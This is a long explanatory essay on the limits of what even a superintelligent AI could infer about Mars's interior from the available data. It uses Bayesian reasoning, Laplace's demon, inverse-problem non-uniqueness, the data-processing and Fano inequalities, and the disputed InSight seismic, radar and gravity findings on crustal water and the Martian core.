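# Could any AI know what lies under the surface of Mars? Limits of prediction and control

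## What does it mean to say that no AI could know what lies under Mars?

From 2018 to 2022, NASA's InSight lander used a seismometer to record marsquakes from Elysium Planitia, a volcanic plain on Mars. Either there is liquid water in the rock 15 kilometres below the lander or there isn't, and nobody knows which. No drill on Mars has come near that depth, so what scientists believe about that rock rests on indirect evidence, such as the speed of seismic waves.

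An AI could be arbitrarily intelligent and still lack the one measurement it needs to know what lies under Mars. This matters to debates about superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, though still subject to physical law. People can easily assume that such a system would know everything, and could therefore foresee what people will do and arrange their future for them. The Mars example challenges the first of these assumptions. It is harder to say whether the same limit applies to the weather, or to people and their politics.

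### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Whether there is liquid water 15 kilometres below InSight is a contingent fact.
2. The answer does not follow from the laws of nature alone.
3. The available data (every observation a system can use, including what it learned in training) fit more than one answer.
4. Computing adds no observations.
5. So no system, however intelligent, can know the answer from those data.

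A contingent fact is one that could have been otherwise. Whether there is water under Elysium Planitia is contingent, because the laws of physics allow either answer, so a system can't settle it by reasoning alone. A system in a sealed room can establish by reasoning that 7 is prime, because that fact is not contingent.

The second premise holds even if the universe is deterministic, meaning that each state of the world fixes the next. Laws of nature describe how one state turns into another, but a prediction also needs a starting state. For Mars, that would include how much water the young planet collected and where the crust later cracked.

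Much about deep Mars can be worked out from physical laws and a few well-measured numbers. For example, we can estimate the pressure 15 kilometres down without going there to measure it. Wright, Morzfeld and Manga (2024) use an average crustal density of about 2,580 kilograms per cubic metre in *Liquid water in the Martian mid-crust*. Multiplying that by Martian gravity (3.7 metres per second squared) and a depth of 15,000 metres gives a pressure of about 143 million pascals from the overlying rock, roughly 1,400 times the air pressure at sea level on Earth. So "no AI could know what lies under Mars" is false if it means that no AI could know anything about what is down there. The claim has to be about particular facts that the measured numbers do not determine.

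### Probability, priors and bits

It is more useful to ask how confident an AI can justifiably be about what lies under Mars than whether it can be certain. If knowing required absolute certainty, nobody would know much about anything, and the claim that no AI could know what lies under Mars would be trivially true.

Probability here describes a state of knowledge. The rock under InSight is either wet or dry, and a 60% chance that it is wet reflects someone's incomplete information about it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the idea with three urns, A, B and C, in an 1814 book translated into English as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902). One urn holds only black balls and the other two hold only white ones. A person who knows only this should put the probability of drawing a black ball from urn C at one third. If they learn that urn A holds white balls,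 the probability rises to one half, and if they then learn that urn B does too, black becomes certain, although the contents of urn C have not changed.

The probability a person or system starts with, before taking some piece of data into account, is the prior. Revising it in the light of the data is updating, and the rule for doing so is Bayes' theorem:

P(water | data) = P(data | water) × P(water) / P(data)

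The vertical bar means "given". As an invented example, suppose a system's prior for water is 50%, and it then receives a seismic reading that wet rock would produce 80% of the time and dry rock 40% of the time. Imagine 100 planets that match what the system knew beforehand, 50 wet and 50 dry. The reading would appear on 40 of the wet planets and 20 of the dry ones. Since 40 of those 60 planets are wet, the probability of water rises from 50% to about 67%.

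Given the same reading, a system with a prior of 10% would end up at only 18%, and both systems' arithmetic would be correct. Something similar happened in real research when Wright and colleagues let their model include much denser minerals. Wet and dry pores came out almost equally probable, but the researchers rejected that case because it implied rock more porous than other evidence allows.

If dry rock also produced the reading 80% of the time, 40 wet planets and 40 dry ones would give it, and the probability that the planet is wet would stay at 50%. A faster computer would only reach the same result sooner. When two answers make the data equally probable, no analysis of the data can favor one over the other, and the system is left with its prior.

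The bit gives a way of measuring how much is missing. One bit is the information it takes to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally probable. In general, someone who gives "yes" a probability p is short by

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At 50% the system lacks one full bit. At 67% it still lacks about 0.92, so the first reading supplied a mere 0.08 of a bit. The second reading supplied nothing. A rock sample from the right spot and depth would supply whatever was still missing, and no genius would be needed to read it.

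The published work suggests that the data do little to settle whether the rock under Mars holds liquid water. Wright and colleagues first concluded that water-filled fractures explain the seismic and gravity data best. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Liquid water might not be the only answer*, then found that pores filled with clay or calcite explain them equally well. Wright's team replied, in *Reply to Xiao et al.* (2025), that wet solutions turn up more often than dry ones but that neither is favored at the 95% confidence level.

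That makes the third premise the most open to doubt of the four. It is a claim about the data, but the support for it comes from what human scientists have managed to do with them. A better analyst might find a clue in the existing recordings that others missed, or a reason in mineral physics to rule out the dry solutions. If so, the data never fit both answers, the premise was false, and the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The argument shows that intelligence cannot make up for missing information, but it gives no way to tell whether the information really is missing.

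The fourth premise is stronger. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) applies it to an AI system that tries to improve itself. He says the quality of a system's predictions depends on its prior, its data, and how accurately and how fast it computes the update. Rewriting its own code can make that computation more accurate and faster, up to a limit. It cannot give the system a better prior, because any good reason for changing the prior would itself be data. To get new data, the system has to interact with what it is learning about.

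A system could guess correctly without knowing the answer. If it flipped a coin to answer whether there is water under InSight, it would have an even chance of being right.

### A weak reading and a strong one

"No AI could know" can mean that no system can deduce the answer from today's data (the weak reading) or that no system could ever learn it (the strong reading).

The Mars example, as it stands, supports only the weak reading, because its third premise is about the data available now, and more can be collected. More seismometers would narrow the range of answers, and a deep enough borehole would settle the question. Such a borehole may be extremely expensive and may never be drilled, but it is physically possible. Wright and colleagues write of waiting for new missions and data from Mars.

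Whether there is water is therefore an unobserved fact. Nobody has measured it yet, though a suitable instrument could. An unobservable fact is one that no measurement available to the observer could ever reveal. The usual candidate is an event so far away that its light will never reach the observer. Whether rock at 15 kilometres is wet or dry doesn't support the strong reading, which requires an unobservable fact.

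The strong reading, that no AI could *ever* know about the water, claims too much, since an AI could send a drill. This objection does not refute the weak reading, because drilling is a way of getting new data. The weak reading limits only what a system can conclude before the results come in. The objection does show that a superintelligent system need not rely on existing data. It could work out which measurement would be most informative, design the instrument, and request or arrange the launch.

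### Laplace's intelligence

An old idea, also from Laplace's essay, underlies the slide from "very intelligent" to "all-knowing". Laplace asks the reader to imagine an intelligence that at one instant knows every force in nature and the position of everything that exists, and is vast enough to analyse all of this. It would cover the largest bodies and the lightest atom in a single formula. Laplace writes that for this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

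Laplace assumes from the outset that this being has unlimited power of analysis and complete information about the forces and the state of the world. Only the first is part of intelligence. A superintelligence, as people normally define it, has great analytical power but only the information that its instruments and records provide.

The Mars argument is against the habit of picturing a superintelligent machine as Laplace's intelligence, which *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) also criticises. It does not refute Laplace. The intelligence he imagined would know whether there is water under InSight, because he stipulated that it knows the position of every water molecule. Laplace did not have this habit himself. He thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described, and he wrote the rest of the book about how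 to reason without its advantages.

Laplace's intelligence would know the past and the future equally well, but for everyone else it helps to distinguish prediction, retrodiction and control. Prediction uses what is known now to infer what will happen later, retrodiction uses it to infer what happened earlier, and control means acting to bring an outcome about. Halley's comet, Laplace's favourite success story, illustrates prediction and retrodiction without control, because the astronomers who studied it could not change its path. Edmond Halley used retrodiction when he recognised that the comet of 1682 was the same one people had seen in 1531 and 1607. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759. Laplace reports that observation confirmed the prediction.

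The question about Martian water concerns a hidden fact about the present, so answering it is neither prediction nor retrodiction. The distinction matters because people interested in the argument seldom care about Mars and instead want a conclusion about the future, usually about human beings.

### From Mars to human affairs

Getting there takes two further steps. The first goes from limited knowledge to limited forecasting: a system that cannot know the present state of the world in full cannot work out what the world will do next. The second goes from limited forecasting to limited control: a system that cannot foresee how people will act cannot steer them, so it cannot plan a society's future, however intelligent it is. (Whether humans can predict or control an AI is a different question, and nothing about the rock under Mars answers it.)

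Neither step follows from the argument about Mars, though both have some appeal. The first doesn't follow because ignorance of a fact undermines a forecast only if the fact affects the outcome. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without knowing what lies under Elysium Planitia, because the moon's motion does not depend on it. To justify the first step, one would have to show that the events in question depend on details nobody has measured, which may well be true of some events and false of others.

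The second step is doubtful because control may not require a forecast. A driver keeps a car in its lane through gusts of wind she didn't foresee, because she watches the road and corrects. Perhaps no one can steer a society this way, because errors in human affairs take too long to show or are too hard to correct. But that claim needs its own argument, and the example of the water under InSight doesn't support it.

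Laplace warns that in what he calls the moral sciences, each inference follows from the one before it only with some probability, so the chance of error grows with the length of the chain, whereas in mathematics the most distant consequence is as certain as the principle it came from. In his example, a report that passes through twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten, ends up with a probability below one eighth. The argument from Mars to human affairs has only three links, which are the argument about data, the step to forecasting and the step to control. But someone who gave each link an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, should give the whole chain about 51%.

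## What is known about the inside of Mars, and how was it learned?

Data on the deep interior of Mars are sparse. The drills on NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers reach only a few centimetres into the rock. A proposed mission, Mars Life Explorer, would drill two metres down to look for life, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Surprise, Surprise*. Even on Earth, the deepest borehole, on Russia's Kola Peninsula, stops at about 12 kilometres, short of the 15 kilometres in question under InSight. To study Mars below the reach of drills, scientists depend on instruments on the surface or overhead.

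### Tracking, radar and one seismometer

The oldest method is to track spacecraft by radio, which needs no instrument on Mars. When a spacecraft speeds up or slows down, the frequency of its signal shifts, so engineers on Earth can follow its motion and work out how strongly the planet pulls on it, and from that the planet's mass. Guinard, Fienga and colleagues (2024), in *Coupled geophysical and thermal constraints link between Mars basal molten layer*, use a mass of 6.417 × 10²³ kilograms and a mean radius of 3,389.5 kilometres, which give an average density of about 3,930 kilograms per cubic metre. They put the crust's density at about 2,900, so there must be much denser material further down.

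The moment of inertia, which measures how far a body's mass lies from its spin axis, gives an idea of where that material is. Divided by the body's mass and the square of its radius, the moment of inertia is 0.4 for a ball of uniform density and less for a ball that is denser near the centre. For Mars it is 0.364. Tracking also detects tides. The planet flexes slightly as the sun and the moon Phobos pull on it, and a planet with a liquid core flexes more than a solid one.

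These numbers describe the planet as a whole, and many different interiors match them. Guinard and colleagues randomly generated models of a layered planet and kept those that agreed with the measured mass, radius, moment of inertia and tides. Nearly 3,000 of the models they kept had an entirely liquid core, and more than 3,200 had a solid inner core. The radius of the inner core ranged from 5 to nearly 800 kilometres, almost the whole range the team tried.

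Gravity data can also show differences between regions. A 2026 paper, *Tidal tomography reveals a thermal anomaly beneath Mars’s crustal dichotomy*, infers that the mantle (the thick layer of rock between crust and core) under the southern highlands is 200 to 400 °C warmer than expected. Marsquakes offer some independent support, because waves from a nearby part of the highlands lose energy faster than those from the northern lowlands, as they would in hotter rock.

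Radar on an orbiter sends radio pulses into the ground, and part of each pulse bounces back wherever one material meets another. The delay gives the depth of the boundary, and the strength of the echo is a clue to the materials on either side. Because the ground absorbs the signal, no radar at Mars can reach the rock 15 kilometres under InSight. Radar on a rover reaches down about 100 metres and radar in orbit less than 5 kilometres, as Sun, Tkalčić and colleagues (2025) note in *Seismic evidence of liquid water at the base of Mars’ upper crust*.

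Seismic waves travel all the way through Mars. InSight recorded more than 1,300 marsquakes, according to Science News' *Seismic waves suggest Mars has a solid heart*. Each quake sends out P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path, and slower S waves, which shake it from side to side. Both travel faster in stiffer rock. S waves cannot cross a liquid, because a liquid does not spring back when pushed sideways.

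The P wave arrives first, and the gap before the S wave grows with distance. The gap would be about 16 seconds for every 100 kilometres if P waves travelled at 4.1 kilometres per second and S waves at 2.5, the speeds Wright and colleagues use for the middle crust. On Earth, seismologists locate an earthquake by comparing many stations. Mars had only one station, so they could usually tell how far away a marsquake was but often had only a rough idea of its direction.

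### Water under InSight

Before InSight, many planetary scientists reasonably expected plenty of ice in the ground near the Martian equator, but the first good measurement contradicted them. Vashan Wright and three co-authors compared seismic wave speeds in the top 300 metres with rock models, running each model 10,000 times to allow for uncertainties. Loose, mostly uncemented material with little or no ice fitted best. "Our models predicted that there should still be frozen ground at that latitude," Scripps Institution of Oceanography quotes co-author Michael Manga as saying.

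In a 2024 paper, Wright, Manga and Matthias Morzfeld inferred water much further down, between about 11.5 and 20 kilometres. They used only three numbers, the rock's P-wave speed, S-wave speed and density, to try to estimate six unknown properties: the amount of pore space, the shape of the pores, the share of that space filled with water, and the density and two kinds of stiffness of the mineral grains. The best match was igneous rock with thin, water-filled cracks making up about 17% of its volume. If the crust is similar all over Mars, the water would be enough to cover the planet to a depth of 1 to 2 kilometres.

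Most of the evidence for water comes from the P-wave speed. Water resists squeezing but not sideways shaking, so water in the cracks speeds up P waves and hardly affects S waves. An earlier study that had only S-wave speeds could not distinguish wet cracks from dry ones. Wright and colleagues list speeds from four seismic studies, but only one gives a P-wave speed for this layer, between 3.75 and 4.55 kilometres per second. Nobody has measured the layer's density directly, so the team estimated it from figures for the shallower crust and for the crust as a whole.

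In *Metamorphism in a wet Martian middle crust*, Palin, Wade and Dyck (2024) disputed the choice of minerals. They argued that igneous rock could not have sat in hot water for three billion years without turning into other minerals. They calculated that one such altered rock has a density of 2,613 kilograms per cubic metre, well within the range Wright's team was trying to match, so the low density doesn't by itself require water-filled cracks. The alteration would still have needed water, but that water could now be locked up inside the minerals.

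In March 2025 Bruce Jakosky, a planetary scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, replied in a letter that InSight's results do not require a water-saturated mid-crust. He does expect water or ice somewhere in the crust, according to Space.com's *What happened to all the water on Mars?*, but considers detecting it a hard, unsolved problem. Wright and colleagues agreed with him that a range of probable explanations is not a definitive answer. They objected to Palin's team that a candidate rock must match the density and both wave speeds at the same time.

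The dry alternatives of Xiao and colleagues match all three. In one of them, pores make up 40% of the rock and clay fills nine tenths of that space. In another, pores make up 20% and calcite fills 70% of them. Wright's team had rejected a solution with 29% pores as unrealistic for rock so deep, but in the 40% case the clay would leave only a tenth of the pore space open. Xiao's team also studied the crust 3,500 to 4,500 kilometres from the lander, using waves that had bounced off layers there on their way to InSight. The waves travelled 7 to 10% more slowly there than under the lander, which might suggest water, but solid fillings could also explain the difference.

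Opinion about the mid-crust therefore changed without any new measurement of it. Wright's team became less confident about water there because they and others had tried a wider range of rocks.

Sun and colleagues reanalysed the recordings and placed the water higher up. When a P wave from below crosses a boundary, part of it turns into an S wave and arrives slightly later, and seismologists can work out the boundary's depth from the delay. Earlier analyses had filtered out frequencies above 2 hertz, but Sun's team used two meteorite impacts and one large marsquake with usable signals up to 4 hertz. Higher frequencies have shorter wavelengths, which can reveal thinner layers. The team found a layer between 5.4 and 8 kilometres down in which S waves slow to between 1.2 and 1.5 kilometres per second, about as slow as in the broken material near the surface.

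They interpret this layer as porous rock full of water. The layer is 2.6 kilometres thick, so if pores make up 20 to 30% of the rock, it would hold enough water to cover Mars to a depth of 520 to 780 metres. This is close to the 710 to 920 metres they calculate are missing after subtracting the water that escaped to space, became part of minerals or remains as ice.

The slow layer is better evidence for cracks than for water, because Sun and colleagues measured S-wave speeds, which water hardly affects. Their case for water therefore depends on the temperature, which they estimate rises above freezing at about 5 kilometres, and on the match between the amount of water in the layer and the amount missing from Mars. That match is weaker than it looks because estimates of how much water Mars began with range from 100 to 1,500 metres, and the team subtracted the planet's losses from the highest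 figure. If Mars had started with 800 metres, the same subtraction would leave between 10 and 220 metres unaccounted for. The amount in the layer is also uncertain. Gravity studies suggest that only 12 to 15% of the rock is pore space, which would reduce the estimate for the layer to between 310 and 390 metres.

The two interpretations that involve water also compete. Sun's team cites a model in which the weight of the overlying rock closes the pores below about 11 kilometres. If the model is right, there is little room for water where Wright's team placed it.

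### The bright patch under the south polar ice

Radar has also provided disputed evidence of liquid water. In 2018 scientists working with MARSIS, a radar on Europe's Mars Express orbiter, reported an unusually strong echo from under the ice near the south pole. They interpreted it as a sign of a lake, because liquid water reflects radar well, while most other materials let the pulse through or absorb it. Others suggested that the lake was very salty, since salt would help it stay liquid under so much ice.

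A second radar, SHARAD on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, had passed over the area for almost 20 years without detecting anything at that depth. This was partly because SHARAD's antenna is at the back of the orbiter, whose body blocks some of the signal. JPL's *NASA Orbiter Shines New Light on Long-Running Martian Mystery* (2025) describes how engineers found a way to roll the orbiter 120 degrees safely, so that more of the signal would reach the ground.

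On 26 May 2025 the orbiter made the roll over the supposed lake, a patch about 20 kilometres across beneath 1,500 metres of ice. SHARAD finally detected an echo, but it was faint, and a lake should have produced a strong one. When the orbiter repeated the manoeuvre over neighbouring ground, SHARAD detected no echo, so the spot does seem unusual. Gareth Morgan and Than Putzig, who led the work, think the echo may come from a smooth surface, such as an old lava flow, in a region where most of the ground under the ice is rough.

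Morgan told JPL that the result "won't settle the debate" but makes the idea of a lake very hard to defend. The caution is reasonable, because MARSIS uses lower frequencies than SHARAD and their echoes are not directly comparable. Still, this is much stronger evidence than anyone has for or against water in the mid-crust. The scientists got it without a new spacecraft, by finding a way to make a different measurement with an instrument that had been in orbit since 2006.

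### The core

Tracking had already ruled out an entirely solid core before InSight landed. The lander was meant to measure the core's size, and in 2021 Simon Stähler and colleagues used its recordings to estimate the radius at 1,830 kilometres, give or take 40. They based this on S waves that had bounced off the top of a liquid deep inside the planet. A core that large had to be surprisingly low in density, with a good deal of sulphur, oxygen or other light elements mixed into the iron.

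A meteorite hit Mars in September 2021, and the seismic waves from the impact changed researchers' picture of the planet's interior, according to Scientific American's *Mars Has a Surprise Layer of Molten Rock Inside*. Some of the P waves travelled along the bottom of the mantle and arrived later than they would have through solid rock. Two teams concluded in 2023 that a layer of molten rock about 150 kilometres thick surrounds the metal core. Amir Khan's team thought the layer was fully molten, while Henri Samuel's thought it changed gradually from mush to liquid, according to Eos' *Mars’s Interior May Have an Extra Layer of Molten Rock*.

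With a layer of molten rock around it, the core must be smaller than first estimated. Guinard and colleagues quote Khan's team as putting the layer's thickness at 145 kilometres and the core's radius at 1,690, give or take 50. Together these make 1,835 kilometres, almost exactly the core radius estimated in 2021. The earlier team had located the top of the liquid correctly but assumed that the liquid was all metal. They could not have detected the error from S waves, which bounce off molten rock just as they bounce off molten iron. The smaller core has about a fifth less volume, so it must also be denser, as planetary scientists had expected.

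It is not yet known whether the molten layer exists. Duncan, King and Weller point out in *The Case for a Completely Solid Martian Mantle* that geophysical models of the layer seem to need either a strong chemical gradient or a liquid about as viscous as the solid rock above it. Molten silicate at those pressures is less viscous than honey, and more than 10²⁰ times less viscous than those models suggest.

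Laboratory work from September 2026 gives some support to the idea of a molten layer, though it can't show that Mars has one. In *Experimental constraints on a long-lived magma layer at the Martian core–mantle boundary*, Pierru, Gréaux and colleagues (2026) heated a material with the composition of Martian mantle at the pressure found about 1,550 kilometres down. It began to melt about 100 °C below the temperature that earlier experiments had indicated. The first melt to form was so rich in iron that it was at least about as dense as the surrounding rock, so on Mars it could sink and collect on top of the core. But a small amount of melt did not slow seismic waves nearly enough to match InSight's data. Matching the data would require large regions made mostly of melt.

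*Seismic detection of a 600-km solid inner core in Mars* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) claimed that the middle of the core is solid. This was hard to test because no marsquake had happened in the right place for a wave to pass straight through the centre and reach InSight. The team instead used 23 closer marsquakes, whose waves can cross the core, bounce off its far side and cross it again. Because these returning waves are very faint, the researchers lined up the recordings at the first P wave and combined them, so that a signal with the same timing in every marsquake would stand out from the noise.

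The waves that crossed the core arrived 50 to 200 seconds earlier than they would have if the core were all liquid, so they had passed through material in which they travel faster. Another signal, 604 seconds after the first P wave, fits a reflection from the surface of a solid inner core. From these arrival times, the team calculated an inner core radius of 613 ± 67 kilometres, which is about 18% of the planet's radius and very close to the proportion on Earth.

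The signals still appeared when the team repeated the analysis 200 times, each time using a random two thirds of the marsquakes. A fully liquid core could produce the early arrivals only if wave speeds rose very steeply towards the centre, which would be hard to explain physically, and it would have no inner surface to cause the reflection. But the main calculation depends on four arrival times, and the researchers acknowledge that uneven structure in the mantle could make the radius less certain than their error bars indicate.

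The solid inner core and the molten layer may not be compatible. Guinard and colleagues combined the tidal data with limits on the planet's temperature and found that Mars could not have both. Bi's team thinks it could, and found a pair of seismic arrivals about 50 seconds apart that might be reflections from the top and bottom of a molten layer, though the signals are too weak to be sure. InSight has sent no data since December 2022, so there are no new marsquake recordings to help settle the question.

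### The heat probe

Temperature matters to nearly all of these disputes, and InSight carried a probe to help measure it. The German Aerospace Center built the probe, a spike about 40 centimetres long that engineers called the mole. It was meant to hammer itself up to five metres into the ground, pulling a tape of temperature sensors behind it, so that scientists could calculate how much heat flows out of the planet.

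The mole started hammering in February 2019 and soon stopped making progress. It needed loose soil to fall in around it and grip its sides, because without friction each stroke made it bounce back. Its designers had planned for the kind of soil earlier missions had found, but the soil at InSight's landing site clumped together, leaving a small pit around the mole. The team tried pressing on the mole and the ground around it with the scoop on the lander's robotic arm, which sometimes helped, but NASA gave up in January 2021 with the top of the mole only just below the surface.

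When InSight launched, no one had observed how that soil would behave, and the whole plan for the probe depended on it. The engineers knew soil mechanics well, but they had no measurements from the top half-metre of the plain where InSight would land.

Without the probe, researchers have to estimate underground temperatures from models, and the estimates differ widely. Sun and colleagues expect about 30 °C at 8 kilometres under InSight. The middle estimate that Palin and colleagues use, a rise of 16 °C per kilometre, gives nearly 130 °C at the same depth if the surface is at 0 °C, as their figures assume. The real surface is colder on average, which would account for part of the difference.

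## Can more computing settle what the data leave open?

InSight's recordings of the Martian mid-crust fit rock whose pores hold water, clay or calcite, and tidal measurements fit a core with or without a solid centre. Scientists can fairly easily calculate the readings each possibility would produce. To find out which is real, they have to work backwards from the readings to the planet's interior, and sometimes no amount of computing makes this possible.

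### Different rocks, same readings

Working back from measurements to the hidden causes that produced them is an inverse problem. The usual way to write one is

d = G(m) + noise

The model m describes the hidden structure, such as the wave speed at every depth. The calculation G turns this structure into the readings a perfect instrument would give, such as the arrival times of seismic waves. The data d are those readings plus random error. Physicists often know G well, but recovering m from d is difficult.

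Sometimes two different structures, m₁ and m₂, would give exactly the same readings, so that G(m₁) = G(m₂). This is called non-uniqueness. As long as the random error doesn't depend on which structure is real, any set of readings d is equally probable under both. A program that receives only d will therefore output m₁ just as often when m₂ is real as when m₁ is. If it is right 90% of the time when m₁ is real, it is wrong at least 90% of the time when m₂ is.

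Repeating the same readings would not help, because averaging them removes the random error but leaves G(m), which is the same for both structures. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, make the general point that no amount of data can identify a cause if the process that produced the data gives the same result for different causes. They class this separately from intractability, where an answer exists but takes too much memory or computing power to reach. A faster computer can help reach such an answer, but it cannot identify a cause when different causes give the same data.

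If the two structures would give slightly different readings, the problem is less severe. A scientist can learn very little at first from a difference much smaller than the random error, but repeated readings help here because averaging them shrinks that error.

Gravity is the classic example of non-uniqueness. *Uniqueness Theorems for Point Source Expansions* (2008) traces it back to Isaac Newton, who proved that a ball whose density depends only on the distance from its centre pulls on everything outside it exactly as a single point of the same mass would. If a gravity survey detects extra mass centred 200 metres underground, a ball 100 metres in radius and 500 kilograms per cubic metre denser than the surrounding rock would explain it. So would a ball 50 metres in radius and 4,000 kilograms per cubic metre denser, because it has an eighth of the volume. No gravity measurement made above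 the ground, however accurate, could distinguish between the two.

Yurtsever, Marzban and Meilă (2010), in *On the Gravitational Inverse Problem*, describe every possible way to rearrange a planet's mass without changing the gravity outside it. If a density ρ fits the measurements, so does

ρ + ∇²χ

where χ is any smooth function that is zero outside the planet. The symbol ∇² stands for the Laplacian, which compares the value of χ at each point with its average just around that point. There are infinitely many such functions. Some of them would make the density negative somewhere, which is physically impossible, but excluding those still leaves more than one answer.

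They also give an intuitive reason. If the strength of gravity is known everywhere on a closed surface around the planet, it can be calculated everywhere farther out, so after a perfect survey from one orbit, a second survey from a higher orbit would add nothing. A gravity survey therefore provides one number for each point on a surface, but describing a planet's density requires one for each point in a volume.

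A second kind of measurement does not always remove the ambiguity. *Some aspects of neural network parameter optimization for joint inversion* (2025) uses a neural network to look for buried sources that explain both gravity and magnetic readings, and notes that the combined problem still has more than one solution.

### A Mars with two layers

A simplified Mars shows how much freedom the measurements leave. Suppose the planet consists of a core with uniform density ρc and a mantle with uniform density ρm, which here includes the crust. Let x be the core's radius divided by the planet's. The mass and radius that Guinard and colleagues use give a mean density of 3,934 kilograms per cubic metre, and their moment-of-inertia factor is 0.3638. The two densities and x must then satisfy two equations:

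ρm + (ρc − ρm)x³ = 3,934

ρm + (ρc − ρm)x⁵ = 3,934 × 0.3638 / 0.4 ≈ 3,578

The first equation describes the planet's mass and contains x³ because the core fills that fraction of the planet's volume. The second describes the moment of inertia and contains x⁵ because each bit of mass contributes in proportion to the square of its distance from the axis, which adds two more powers of x. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (ρc − ρm)(x³ − x⁵) ≈ 356.

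There are two equations and three unknowns, so one unknown is free. Anyone can choose a core radius and then solve for the densities.

| Core radius (fraction of planet's radius) | Core radius (km) | Core density (kg/m³) | Mantle density (kg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1,356 | 10,100 | 3,510 |
| 0.49 | 1,661 | 7,400 | 3,470 |
| 0.54 | 1,830 | 6,600 | 3,430 |

All three rows fit the mass and the moment of inertia exactly. A computer could add a million more rows without helping to identify which one describes Mars. Using a slightly different moment of inertia factor, 0.3644, wouldn't change this, since it would lower the core densities by only about 1%.

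Still, the two measurements settle some questions. The core must be denser than the mantle, because x³ is larger than x⁵ for any fraction below one. The mantle's density is also nearly the same in every row, although the core's is about 50% higher in the first row than in the last. General knowledge about matter rules out some other solutions. A core with only a fifth of the planet's radius would need a density of about 50,000 kilograms per cubic metre, more than twice that of osmium, the densest metal on Earth.

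One seismic measurement, of the core's radius, is enough to determine its density. The first estimate from InSight's recordings was 1,830 kilometres, or 0.54 of the planet's radius, which requires a core density of about 6,600 kilograms per cubic metre. The uncertainty of 40 kilometres in the radius allows only densities between about 6,500 and 6,800.

But this works only if Mars has two layers. If there is molten rock between 1,690 and 1,835 kilometres from the centre, as researchers later proposed, the planet has three layers and five unknowns: two boundary radii and three densities. Seismic waves supply the radii, but the mass and moment of inertia supply only two equations for the three densities, so one density remains undetermined. If the molten layer's density is 4,000, the core's is about 7,200, and if the layer's is 6,000, the core's is about 6,700. Nearly all the liquid-core models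 that Guinard and colleagues kept give this layer a density between 3,620 and 6,840, a range that includes both 4,000 and 6,000.

### Counting the missing bits

The cases so far have involved two structures that give identical or nearly identical readings. Most measurements favour one answer to some extent, and information theory provides a way to measure how much. The mutual information I(X; D) is the number of bits by which knowing the data D reduces uncertainty about the unknown X, averaged over all possible readings.

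In the earlier invented example, wet rock produces a seismic reading 80% of the time and dry rock produces it 40% of the time. When the reading appeared, the system's uncertainty about water fell from one bit to 0.92. If it doesn't appear, the probability of water drops from 50% to 25% and the uncertainty falls to 0.81 bits. The reading appears 60% of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.88 bits and the mutual information is 0.12 bits.

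No processing of the data can raise that number. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(X; f(D)) ≤ I(X; D)

Here f can be any procedure, from rounding the numbers to a thousand years of thought by a superintelligence. The inequality holds because f(D) is connected to X only through D. Someone who has D learns nothing more about X from f(D), since they could have calculated it themselves. So D and f(D) together carry as much information about X as D alone, and f(D) by itself cannot carry more than the two together. It can carry less, because processing often discards information. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) has an informal version: "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it."

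In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) state the rule in a form that also covers programs that use random numbers and programs that choose each measurement based on earlier results. The second kind of program can collect more information by choosing well, but no more than its measurements contain.

The inequality applies only if D includes all the information available to the system. If the system has read every geology textbook, D must include those textbooks as well as InSight's recordings.

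Fano's inequality shows how often a lack of information leads to mistakes. If there are M equally likely possibilities and the data supply I bits, the probability that a guesser picks the wrong one is at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely structures under a landing site and the instruments supply 3 bits of information. Since log₂ 1,024 is 10, the probability of error is at least 1 − 4/10, or 60%, however intelligent the guesser is. To be right 90% of the time, a guesser would need at least 8 bits.

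The guesser usually does worse than the inequality allows. If the 3 bits come from a reading that always rules out seven-eighths of the structures, 128 remain, and a guess will be right less than 1% of the time. Another instrument might identify the structure 30% of the time and reveal nothing otherwise. It would also supply 3 bits on average, but the guesser would be right about 30% of the time.

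Less precise questions are easier to answer. If the 1,024 structures form groups of 8 and the guesser only has to name the right group, the minimum error falls to 43%. With groups of 64, the inequality no longer sets a minimum error above zero.

For a yes-or-no question, this form of the inequality is useless because it gives a negative number. Scarlett and Cevher recommend a more exact form in that case. In the example with 0.12 bits, it implies that any guesser must be wrong at least 29.5% of the time. The best strategy is to say "wet" when the reading appears and "dry" when it doesn't, which is wrong 30% of the time. This takes almost no computing, and a superintelligence with the same reading and prior could not do better.

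### Detail that nobody measured

Scientists often want a single picture even when several fit the data, and then they have to use a prior to choose between them. Suppose an instrument measures only the sum of two pixels and reads 10. The pixels might be 5 and 5, or 2 and 8. Subtracting 3 from one pixel and adding 3 to the other leaves the sum the same, so the instrument cannot detect the change. All the changes an instrument can't detect make up its null space.

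A program designed to prefer smooth images would answer 5 and 5, while one trained on thousands of images in which the second pixel was much brighter might answer 2 and 8. Both answers fit the reading equally well, so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior.

Priors are still useful. The designers of InSight's heat probe were reasonable to rely on what earlier missions had found, even though the soil under the lander turned out to be different. But more data from the wrong places might not have helped them. As Benthall points out, a system that updates correctly on a biased sample can make worse predictions than before.

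Medical scanners have the same problem when they take fewer measurements than the image has pixels, which is common because measurements take time. Neural networks can fill in the rest using a prior learned from earlier images. The result often looks very convincing, but some of the detail may be false. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) uses the term "null space hallucinations" for false structure that comes from the prior and lies in the part of the image that the measurements could not detect.

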